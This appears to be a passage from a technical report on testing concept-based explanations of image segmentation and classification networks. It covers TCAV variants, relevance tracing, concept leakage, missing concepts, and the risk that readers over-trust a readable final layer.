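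Another option is to copy features from elsewhere in the same photograph, for example by replacing a painted line's features with those of bare asphalt nearby. The network computed each copied feature vector from the photograph, although the combination is new. This edit removes everything that distinguishes the line from the asphalt, including its brightness and edges, so it tests the effect of the whole object rather than that of a single concept vector.

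### Editing the image

An image edit tests the name of a concept more directly, because a person can see what has changed. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removes an object by slightly enlarging its true mask, so that no rim remains, and blanking out the area. An in-painting network then fills the gap with plausible background. Removing context objects this way significantly affected the predictions of both classifiers and segmentation networks.

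To test a linear layer, the analyst runs the whole network on the original and edited photographs and computes the concept scores for both. The analyst should first check that the concept's score has fallen in the painted area. If "lane marking" still scores 0.8 there after the markings have been removed, the score was measuring something else. The analyst then compares the change in the network's logits with the change in the layer's. This comparison should exclude the painted area, where the mask ought to change anyway.

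In-painting can leave blurs or seams that themselves affect the network's output. The analyst can estimate this effect with a control edit that paints over an equally large patch of plain road. Properties are harder to edit than objects. To remove an "irregular border" from a lesion, the analyst has to redraw the border, which also changes the lesion's shape and perhaps its area.

### The TCAV score

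The TCAV score from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* replaces the full edit with a gradient. If $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns features into the logit of class k, the sensitivity of image x to a concept with vector v is

$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{h_k(f(x)+\varepsilon v)-h_k(f(x))}{\varepsilon}=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

A positive sensitivity means a tiny step in the concept's direction raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the class's logit, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Nicolson and colleagues explain that a statistical test compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors to check whether the result is more than chance.

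Because the score counts only signs, a sensitivity of 0.001 in every image gives the same score as a sensitivity of 10. The gradient can also miss an effect that has levelled off. If a road logit rises with the lane-marking score up to 0.5 and then stays flat, its gradient at 0.8 is zero, although removing the markings would lower the logit. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) addresses this by moving the features a finite distance and running the later layers again. The larger step captures the effect that the gradient misses, but it also moves the features further from those produced by real images.

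TCAV can contradict a linear layer even when the layer copies the network perfectly. Suppose the road logit is

$$2\,c_{\text{asphalt}} - 0.5\,c_{\text{lane marking}}$$

and the two concept vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The weight of lane marking is negative, but its sensitivity is −0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.7, so its TCAV score is 1. Both numbers are correct. The weight describes a rise in the lane-marking score while the asphalt score stays fixed, whereas a step along the lane-marking vector raises both scores.

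To test the weight itself, the analyst needs a step that leaves the asphalt score unchanged:

$$d=\frac{v_{\text{lane}}-0.6\,v_{\text{asphalt}}}{1-0.6^2}$$

This step raises the lane-marking score by 1 and leaves the asphalt score unchanged, so the logit falls by 0.5, as the lane-marking weight predicts. For a larger vocabulary, each column of the pseudoinverse C⁺ from the previous section gives such a step for one concept, provided no concept vector is a linear combination of the others.

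### From one label to a mask

A segmentation network outputs a logit for each class at each pixel, so TCAV needs a rule for combining them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, counted every pixel as a separate sample. They used their interactive system, ConceptExtract, to study a network that labelled each pixel as road, lost cargo or background. A user browsing wrongly labelled patches noticed that the network sometimes missed cargo under tree shadows, and trained a detector for "shadow" from a few labelled examples.

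The TCAV scores indicated that shadow influenced all three labels, and the network did worse on images with shadows than on images with other concepts. Zhao and colleagues then darkened one side of a random line across the cargo in training photographs and fine-tuned the network on the altered photographs. The IoU for road rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, and for lost cargo from 50.6% to 53.1%. On DeepLabV3+, the IoU for lost cargo rose from 57.4% to 58.6%, while the IoU for the other two classes didn't change.

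They took the improvement as confirmation that shadow mattered. But they did not compare against a network fine-tuned for equally long without the added shadows, so extra training may account for part of the gain. A more direct test would be to add the same artificial shadows to test photographs and compare the masks before and after.

Counting pixels separately also gives large regions most of the votes, and neighbouring pixels nearly always vote alike. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, instead gave each input one vote. They explained a U-Net-based network that forecasts rain over Korea from radar images and assigns each pixel to one of eight levels of intensity. For each level k, they added up the logits over the pixels that the network assigned to that level, and computed the sensitivity of the sum:

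$$\Psi_k(x)=\sum_{p:\,\text{label}(p)=k}\mathrm{logit}_k(p),\qquad S_k(x)=\nabla \Psi_k\cdot v$$

The importance of a concept is the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity, among those where level k in fact occurred.

The 63 concepts were weather mechanisms and rain patterns that forecasters had named in their reports. Typhoons, isolated thunderstorms and fronts scored high for the heaviest rain, over 30 mm per hour, while wind-direction concepts such as "southerlies" scored low. "Convectional" also scored low, although convection matters for rainfall. Kim and colleagues suggest that its examples came from different stages of a storm, so the average vector fitted none of them well. They compared the scores only with one another, because nobody had established what counts as a good score.

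They also moved the features along two concept vectors and looked at the new forecasts. Adding "easterlies rainfall" enlarged an area of heavier rain in the south of one rain system, and subtracting it shrank the area. A linear layer needs this kind of test, although two examples are too few to tell how often it succeeds.

Summing logits over pixels can hide effects that cancel out, just as averaging contributions can. The sum also covers only pixels that already have the label, so it misses pavement that the concept might cause the network to label as road. Running the decoder once on f + εv, with a small ε, gives an approximate sensitivity at every pixel. The analyst can then average over any region, including the wrongly labelled strip that a reviewer asks about.

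### Scores that change between runs

A concept with no real effect should score about 0.5, but its TCAV score can jump each time the analyst fits the concept vector to new example images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain why more examples don't solve this. For a single image, they model the estimated sensitivity as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of example images. The chance that it is positive is

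$$P(S>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is zero, this chance is one half for every N. The estimate gets closer to zero as N grows, but its sign remains a coin toss.

The usual remedy is to split the examples into batches, fit a vector to each and average the scores. Averaging reduces the variance, but each vector now comes from fewer examples, which pulls the average score towards 0.5 even for concepts that matter. α-TCAV uses all the examples for one vector and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

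$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_k(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity for image i across refits of the vector, and κ sets how sharply the vote changes with the sensitivity. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior knowledge of its value. Suppose $\tau_i$ is 0.05 and two refits give sensitivities of 0.02 and −0.01. Ordinary TCAV gives votes of 1 and 0, while α-TCAV gives votes of 0.66 and 0.42.

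The formulas of Schnoor and colleagues give the following variances for one image and a concept with no effect:

| Score | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.250 |
| Average over five batches | 0.050 |
| α-TCAV matched to five batches (κ = 0.5) | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV as a probability (κ = 1) | 0.083 |

None of these values depends on N, so the graded vote reduces the instability without eliminating it. The version that can be interpreted as a probability varies more than the five-batch average.

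Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on a bird classifier with ten attributes, ten species and 250 refits per setting. Ordinary TCAV varied the most, but smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. The choice of reference examples mattered more. A vector computed from all birds with and without an attribute partly separates species, because some species have the attribute more often. Comparing birds within each species could give considerably different scores, and smoothing can't remove this confounding. For a street network, the equivalent precaution is to compare shaded road with unshaded road and shaded pavement with unshaded pavement, and then average the two differences.

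### Tracing relevance through the network's channels

L-CRP, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, starts from the network's own channels instead of a vocabulary. It takes the logits of a class at the pixels with that label and passes them backwards through the network, layer by layer, as "relevance". Each unit j distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

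$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2.0, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions shows how much the channel contributed to the mask. A person can find out what the channel detects by looking at the training images where it was most relevant. Passing relevance backwards from that channel alone gives a heat map of where in the image its evidence comes from.

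Dreyer and colleagues tested the rankings by deletion and insertion. In deletion, they set the most relevant channels to zero one by one and measured the mean change in the mask's logits. In insertion, they started with every channel at zero and restored the most relevant ones first. The table covers a U-Net on street scenes and DeepLabV3+ on everyday photographs, with scores averaged over several layers. Higher scores are better. The three LRP rows show results for different versions of the backward rule.

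| Ranking of channels | U-Net, deletion | U-Net, insertion | DeepLabV3+, deletion | DeepLabV3+, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.54 | 5.38 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| LRP-γ | 4.51 | 5.16 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.24 | 4.64 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 5.27 | 3.79 | 3.91 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 5.25 | 3.66 | 3.77 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 3.49 | 2.10 | 2.36 |

LRP-ε did best on the U-Net, but both gradient methods beat it on DeepLabV3+. Ranking channels by activation, meaning how strongly they respond to the image, was clearly worst on both. A concept score is also a kind of activation. A high score for "kerb" shows that kerbs are detectable in the features, but it doesn't show that the network uses them for the road mask. The fitted weight is supposed to show whether it does, but this experiment didn't test fitted weights.

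Dreyer and colleagues looked for context bias by computing a context score for each channel, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object. In the photograph of the horse, a channel for vertical bars pointed to the hurdle. They checked the scores by replacing backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between the scores and these changes was 69.4% for L-CRP and 24.7% for Grad-CAM. This supports L-CRP's localisation, but both measures are based on relevance, so the test doesn't show how much the masks changed.

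The tests that did measure outputs used an object detector, not a segmentation network. Its frisbee detections relied on channels that respond to dogs. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% on average in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. These results are not directly comparable, because painting out the dog removes all evidence of it, while other channels may still carry some after the chosen ones are set to zero. The first result also comes from a single photograph, while the second is an average.

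The same detector relied more on people to find surfboards than on surfboards to find people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Counting how often classes occur together is therefore an easy way to choose which concepts to remove first.

### Flood maps

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to PIDNet, a fast segmentation network that outlines floodwater in drone photographs. PIDNet had a mean IoU of 0.833 on 244 validation images. It has three parallel branches, for detail, context and boundaries, and merges them partly by multiplying one signal by another that acts as a gate. The relevance rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

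They deleted and inserted channels for 100 validation images. LRP-ε, the gradient and Grad-CAM ranked the channels best, and ranking by activation was only slightly better than a random order. This agrees with the earlier result, which came from a different network and a different kind of image.

However, they tested only the last four convolutional layers, after the branches have merged, because it was unclear how to compare channels in parallel branches. Relevance reaches these layers before it gets to any gate, so the experiment doesn't test the gate rule. If the boundary branch influences the flood mask mainly by opening and closing a gate, the rule will give that influence no relevance. Editing the boundary features and running the rest of PIDNet would reveal the influence.

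### Lessons from a pixel benchmark

Sakib and colleagues' benchmark tests heat maps, not concepts, but anyone who ranks concepts by deletion will face the same choices. It includes a deletion test, which blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in the target region, and an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and restores those pixels. The table gives the average gain in the network's confidence on two datasets.

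| Method | SBD | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients (Seg-Grad-CAM) | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Gradients at each position (Seg-XRes-CAM) | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Masking regions | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Masking and gradients combined | 0.114 | 0.074 |

Masking regions did best in the deletion test but worst in the insertion test, so an analyst who reports only one of them can affect which method ranks first, perhaps without realising it. Sakib and colleagues observe that insertion favours broad maps, and they don't use it alone to rank methods. The gains also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.196 for the highest gain.

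The benchmark also blanks out highly ranked pixels outside the target region and counts a large effect on the region against the map. This is reasonable if the evidence should lie inside the object. But when the purpose is to find context bias, large effects from outside the region are the results of interest, and the benchmark would penalize a map that correctly marks the hurdle as evidence for the horse.

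For Seg-XRes-CAM on DeepLabV3, blanking out the pixels outside the region changed the confidence by about 2.6 times its original value. A drop can't exceed the original value, so the confidence must have risen several times over on some images, which is possible only where it was low to begin with. The benchmark uses the annotators' mask as the region, which includes objects that the network barely detected. To explain the network's own labels, an analyst should use the network's mask and report absolute changes alongside relative ones.

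### When the tests and the weights disagree

If the layer predicts a large change but the network's output barely changes, the weight isn't evidence that the network depends on the concept. The weight can still correctly describe how the concept and the label vary together in the data. Before drawing a conclusion about the network, the analyst should rule out faults in the test.

| Result | Possible reasons | Next check |
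|---|---|---|
| The layer predicts a large change, but the network hardly reacts | The concept stands in for a correlated one, or the edit left copies of it | Train a new probe on the edited features, then remove the correlated concept |
| The network reacts strongly, but the layer predicts little | Missing context or a nonlinear effect, or features too unnatural for the decoder | Make random edits of the same size, then remove the concept in small steps |
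| The weight and the sensitivity have opposite signs | The concept vectors overlap | Take a step that keeps the other scores fixed |
| The feature edit has an effect, but the image edit has none | The vector measures something other than its name | Inspect the concept map before and after the image edit |
| The image edit has an effect, but the feature edit has none | The vector covers only part of the concept, or the in-painting left traces | Paint over an unrelated patch of the same size |

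These comparisons need many images, because the layer's prediction can match or miss the network's change by chance on a single image. The analyst can plot the network's change against the layer's prediction, with one point per image. If the points lie along a line with a slope of 0.3, the layer correctly predicts which images change most but overstates the effect about threefold. If the points show no trend, the weight doesn't predict the effect of removing the concept.

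Removing concepts one at a time can also make a network look less dependent on them than it is. Suppose a road logit is twice the larger of the asphalt and lane-marking scores, and both scores are 1 on roads and 0 elsewhere. A surrogate with a squared penalty gives each concept a weight of about 1, so it predicts a drop of 1 when either concept is removed. The network's logit doesn't drop at all, because the larger score is still 1. Removing both concepts lowers it by 2. Concepts that often appear together should therefore be tested in pairs as well as singly, even if the single removals had no effect.

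## How a well-fitting explanation can still mislead

A linear layer can match a network's masks closely, with stable weights, and still mislead readers about the network. The vocabulary may lack a concept the network relies on, or the scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The layer may describe a new model instead of the original network. Readers may also trust the whole explanation because they can check its last step. The experiments below used simulations and classifiers, not segmentation networks, so the examples about masks are invented.

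### A cause that the vocabulary leaves out

Suppose a segmentation network's ship logit is twice its "water" score and depends on nothing else. The analyst's vocabulary contains "hull" but not "water". Both scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the photographs mostly show hulls with water around them. A least-squares fit to the ship logit then gives hull the weight

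$$w_{\text{hull}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(2\,c_{\text{water}},\,c_{\text{hull}})}{\mathrm{Var}(c_{\text{hull}})}=2\times0.9=1.8$$

and explains 0.9² = 81% of the logit's variance (an R² of 0.81). A reader would conclude that the network recognises ships mainly by their hulls. Yet removing the hull changes nothing in the network, as long as the water score stays the same.

The usual statistics don't show the problem. With 1,000 independent rows, the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 1.75 to 1.85, and more photographs of the same kind would only narrow it.

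Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive a general formula for this effect. They assume normally distributed concepts and a classifier that sees only the known ones. Its weights are proportional to

$$\phi=\psi_k+B_{kk}^{-1}B_{ku}\,\psi_u$$

where $\psi_k$ holds the true weights of the known concepts, $\psi_u$ holds those of the missing concepts, $B_{kk}$ is the covariance among the known concepts, and $B_{ku}$ is the covariance between known and missing ones. The second term is the part of the missing concepts' effect that the known concepts absorb. In the ship example, hull's true weight is 0, so its fitted weight of 1.8 consists entirely of this term. They fitted their models to true labels, but the same formula gives the least-squares weights when the target is a network's logit.

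They also derive the best accuracy that such a classifier can reach:

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\phi^{\top}B_{kk}\,\phi}{T+\sigma^2}}$$

T is the variance that the missing concepts add and the known ones can't recover, and σ² is the noise in the labels. For the ship network there is no noise, the numerator is 1.8² = 3.24, and T is 4 − 3.24 = 0.76. If the network labels a patch as ship whenever the logit is positive, a layer without the water concept still matches its label on 86% of the patches.

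The result is different when the network uses both concepts. Let the ship logit be the hull score plus twice the water score, so hull's true weight is 1. The table shows the analyst's results without a water score.

| Correlation of hull and water | Fitted weight of hull | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 20% |

The weight is nearly three times too large where the fit is best, and it is correct only where the fit is poor. At a correlation of −0.8, which could happen if most of the ships were in dry dock, the explanation would list hulls as evidence against ships.

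A missing concept can also make the known concepts seem to contradict one another, which Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration. They give the example of people who believe the Earth is flat, navigate by their distances from the two poles, and expect that moving towards one pole always takes them away from the other. On a round Earth, a traveller who dives towards the centre gets closer to both. The contradiction disappears only when the travellers add the concept of depth.

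Two known concepts and a third are frustrated if the sign of the relation between the known concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relations with the third. For example, the distances to the poles are negatively related to each other, and depth is negatively related to both. The product of depth's two negative signs is positive, so the three concepts are frustrated.

In 600 simulated datasets, concept models were less accurate when the missing concept contradicted the known ones than when it reinforced them. An ordinary network with access to all the features showed no significant difference between the two cases. The concept models also predicted the known concepts less accurately when the missing concept contradicted them, so a missing concept can damage both the concept scores and the weights when a model learns them together.

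To detect frustration without knowing the missing concept, Parisini and colleagues compare the concept vectors with unnamed directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same features. Ordinary cosine similarity did not reveal the conflict. They had to weight each direction by its effect on the class probability near the decision boundary, using the matrix

$$\bar F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i\,g_i^{\top}$$

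where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example i and $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the features. The similarity of directions q and d is then $q^{\top}\bar F d$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

One test of this used photographs of gulls and terns. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together in these birds, but a solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts and without a gull-like shape. The measured frustration between upperparts and shape was lower after the wing pattern was added to the vocabulary. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 over ten folds, and the missing concept was known in advance.

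The diagnostic would also miss the ship example. If the vocabulary contained "mast" as well as "hull", both would rise with water and with each other, and these three positive relations don't conflict. A missing concept that rises with the known ones is harder to notice than one that conflicts with them, because it improves the fit and inflates the known concepts' weights.

A more direct symptom is the residual, the network's logit minus the layer's. In the first ship example, the residual is uncorrelated with hull but has a correlation of 0.44 with water. The analyst has no water score but can look at the patches with the largest residuals, where the layer's logit will be too high for hulls in dry dock and too low for open water without a ship. After looking at fifty such patches, the analyst has a good chance of naming the missing concept. Once the vocabulary includes water, the fit gives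 water a weight of 2 and hull a weight of 0.

### Scores that carry more than their names say

A concept such as "lane marking" is either present or absent, but its score can take any value between 0 and 1, so the score can also carry other information. Suppose a probe scores lane markings at 0.9 on roads and 0.8 in car parks, because the network's features differ slightly between the two places. A weight of 100 and a bias of −85 turn these scores into road logits of 5 and −5. The layer then separates roads from car parks perfectly using the "lane marking" score, although both have lane markings.

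A weight of 100 might make the analyst suspicious, but standardising the scores hides the large weight. If half the patches are road and half are car park, the standardised scores are 1 and −1, and the weight falls to 5. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the fit would prevent this particular problem, since both scores would become 1.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage results from how such models are trained. Training rewards a score for containing everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A score could therefore encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

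They measured leakage by leaving some properties of the images out of the concept list and testing whether the scores still revealed them:

$$\frac{H(N\mid C)-H(N\mid C,Z)}{H(N)}$$

Here N is a property not on the list, C is the true values of the listed concepts, Z is the model's scores, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result, which should be zero, is the share of the uncertainty about N that the scores remove beyond what the concepts could remove.

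To fix this, they add a training penalty that pulls each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one trained under the strictest version of the penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple controlled images, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, with penalty (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, with penalty (%) |
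|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, object shapes | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, object shapes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, kinds of object | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, kinds of animal | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The clearest example is the MPI3D result, where the model had to identify an object's shape, which was not among its concepts. It predicted every listed concept perfectly and still got the shape right 99.9% of the time, so its scores for other properties must have contained information about shape. When the penalty removed this leaked information, accuracy fell to 24.9%. The ordinary model's weights would have appeared to show how those other properties determine shape, even though they don't.

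The penalty achieved much less on photographs. It barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for varied images. Leakage also meant that users' corrections could increase the error in the ordinary models. When users replaced many scores with the true concept values, they erased information that the last step had learned to use.

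An analyst who explains a frozen segmentation network doesn't train the concept scores and the labels together, but the scores can still reveal the answer. The network's features already contain it, and a concept vector can pick it up by accident. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the task's answer from leakage between concepts. For example, a "kerb" score would leak the answer if it revealed whether a pixel is pavement, and it would leak another concept if it also responded to lane markings.

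### The audit of bird accuracy

Researchers usually test concept bottleneck models on CUB, the set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the reported accuracy the named concepts can explain. They gave several classifiers the annotators' list of attributes for each photograph instead of the photograph itself. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is more than 70%.

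The 37.5% figure is only an approximate ceiling. Only one crowd worker annotated each photograph, so the lists contain mistakes, and an image can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label misses. Still, the gap is large enough that it is worth asking where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

The training labels are one reason a well-fitting explanation can mislead. The majority vote described earlier gives every photograph of a species the same list of attributes. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-wide labels agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that scores far above 82% on the species-wide labels must therefore be predicting some attributes that aren't visible. It can do this by recognising the species first and then predicting the attributes listed for it, even though the explanation implies that it identified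 the species from the attributes.

Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 does not solve this problem, because a score of 1 for a leg colour may just mean that the bird belongs to a species with legs of that colour. A linear layer on the scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model identified 69.0% of the birds with graded scores and 68.5% with rounded ones.

Concept embedding models use some information that is not in the scores they show the reader. They show one score per concept but pass a vector for each concept to the last step. When trained on the labels for individual photographs, one such model identified 67.5% of the birds, but a linear layer fitted to its visible scores identified only 52.2%. A linear layer fitted to the vectors identified 68.6%, so the vectors contained the missing information.

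Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the photograph each feature could depend on. BagNet is an image network in which each feature depends on one small square of pixels. In all four rows of the table, the model learned only from species-wide concept labels, and a linear layer then predicted the species from the frozen scores.

| Network | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
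|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet-33 lowered concept accuracy by five points but species accuracy by 29. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area where a person would look for the attribute. Saralajew and colleagues caution that the networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of area. Training BagNet-33 on species as well as concepts raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores themselves to 70.6%.

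A score could come from a small area and still come from the wrong part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the strongest response to a head attribute fell near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest response to a body attribute fell near the body in only 18%. The model often used the head to predict body attributes. Labels for individual photographs gave more balanced results, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body, although tails and legs stayed below 10%.

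The last test, which is easy to repeat on other models, was to blur the part of the bird that a concept refers to and compute the concept's score again. In a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than after blurring a random area. But blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing the concept scores before and after would see almost no difference and couldn't tell why the prediction had changed.

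Features deep inside a segmentation network also draw on a wide area, so a "lane marking" score at one patch may reflect the whole street. The analyst can test for this by blurring the marking and scoring the patch again. If annotators have outlined the concepts in some photographs, the analyst can also fit one linear layer to predict the network's output from the outlines and another to predict it from the scores. Suppose the first layer reaches an IoU of 0.50 with the network's road mask and the second reaches 0.80. Much of the second layer's match then depends on information in the scores that the concept names don't convey. Some of that information may be harmless, such as how worn a marking is, and the blurring test helps to distinguish it from information about the rest of the street.

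If the scores leak, the analyst can retrain the probe on outlines instead of image labels, or take the features from an earlier layer, where each feature covers a smaller area. The BagNet results suggest that using an earlier layer will make the concept scores less accurate, especially for shapes and patterns that don't fit in a small patch.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive, and that a model with an incomplete vocabulary often needs some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. It proposes a training objective that encourages this benign kind of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but they want researchers to locate the extra information before attributing the model's accuracy to the concepts.

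The defence is reasonable for a model that people will use, since they benefit from its accuracy. It is weaker when the purpose is to explain a network. A reviewer who reads a weight of 2.0 for "lane marking" takes it to be about lane markings, and that reading doesn't become correct because the leaked information improves accuracy.

### Explaining the new model instead of the old one

A layer fitted to the annotators' masks is a new model, so its accuracy is not evidence about the original network. Nor is it evidence that the concept scores are right, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed for image classifiers. They call concept vectors "faithful" if the resulting scores match the true concept labels as closely as possible on the images of the task, which is a narrower sense of the word than this report uses.

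The table gives fuller results from their test on computer-drawn objects. The test compares a fitted classifier with the correct rule, using the same concept scores for both. Unlike the classifier, the rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct (%) | Fitted classifier correct (%) | Correct rule correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
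| True labels, same kind of drawing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| A quarter of the labels wrong at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The fitted classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not distinguish good scores from bad ones. Random annotation mistakes did little harm in the third row because they cancel out over many examples, but mistakes that follow a pattern don't. For example, if a labelling model reports "boat" wherever the texture of water appears, the concept vector for "boat" will shift towards water.

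Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition on the label errors. The vector learned from imperfect labels is as good as one learned from true labels if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f(x)\big]=0$$

where $\tilde c(x)$ is the label that the analyst used, $c^*(x)$ is the true label, and f(x) is the network's features. The errors may be large as long as they are unrelated to the features. To check this, an analyst can label a sample by hand and compute the correlation between the errors and each feature.

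The correlation alone is a poor guide to choosing a labelling model. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which made it the best of the three by that criterion. Yet the correct rule got only 4% with its labels, even though 85% of its scores were correct. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these drawings. When a concept is absent from most images, a model that nearly always labels it absent will usually be correct, which probably explains the discrepancy. For rare concepts, the analyst should therefore report how often the model detects the concept when it is present.

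In the second row of the table, the labels were right but the pictures were of the wrong kind. An analyst can test for this without any concept labels for the task, by training a classifier to tell the concept pictures from the task's pictures. If ε is its error rate, the distance between the two sets is approximately

$$\hat d\approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

An error rate of 50% means the classifier can't tell the two image sets apart, and the distance is 0. An error rate of 5% gives a distance of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. Across the pairs of image sets that Schmalwasser and colleagues compared, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept vectors' actual errors. They had only four sets, all artificial, so the test may be less reliable for photographs. It would still be a quick first check for an analyst who wants to explain a driving network using pictures of kerbs from a search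 engine.

None of these measurements compares the new model with an original classifier. The experiment with drawings had no original classifier for the same task, because the frozen network had been trained to identify objects in pictures containing several objects. Even the first row, where everything is correct, shows only that the features contain information about shape, colour and texture and that a new classifier can use it. Conversely, a layer built on random vectors can reproduce an original network exactly, as derived in an earlier section. An explanation of the original network therefore needs both correct names and agreement with that network.

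Defenders of replacements can fairly say that part of this problem disappears if an organisation retires the old network and deploys the replacement. The weights then belong to the model in use, so nobody needs to know whether the two models work the same way. Rudin similarly argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Parisini and colleagues also contrast explanations added after training, which aren't guaranteed to be accurate, with models that have the concepts built in.

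Replacing the old network only partly solves the problem. The replacement still needs scores that measure the named concepts, and the opaque part of the old network still computes them. Test results for the old network no longer apply, so a hospital that has validated a tumour network must validate the replacement too. The solution also fails if the organisation keeps the old network in service but shows reviewers the replacement's weights. A reviewer can check for this by asking which model produces the masks and which output the analyst used as the target.

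### Trust in a readable last step

Readers of a grey-box model can check its last step but not the concept scores it uses, and the arithmetic looks equally exact whether or not those scores are correct. The chance of at least one wrong score rises quickly with the number of concepts. If an explanation lists three concepts, and each score is correct 90% of the time independently of the others, all three are correct only 73% of the time.

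The evidence is mixed on whether this makes people trust a model too much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one by its content. The mere presence of an explanation could increase their reliance on the system. The review also reports that detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations in neuroradiology. However, a list of concepts may be easier to compare with an image than those written reasons were.

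Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied concept bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of them. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve the decisions. People who changed the concept scores often came to trust the model more, and this trust was sometimes misplaced.

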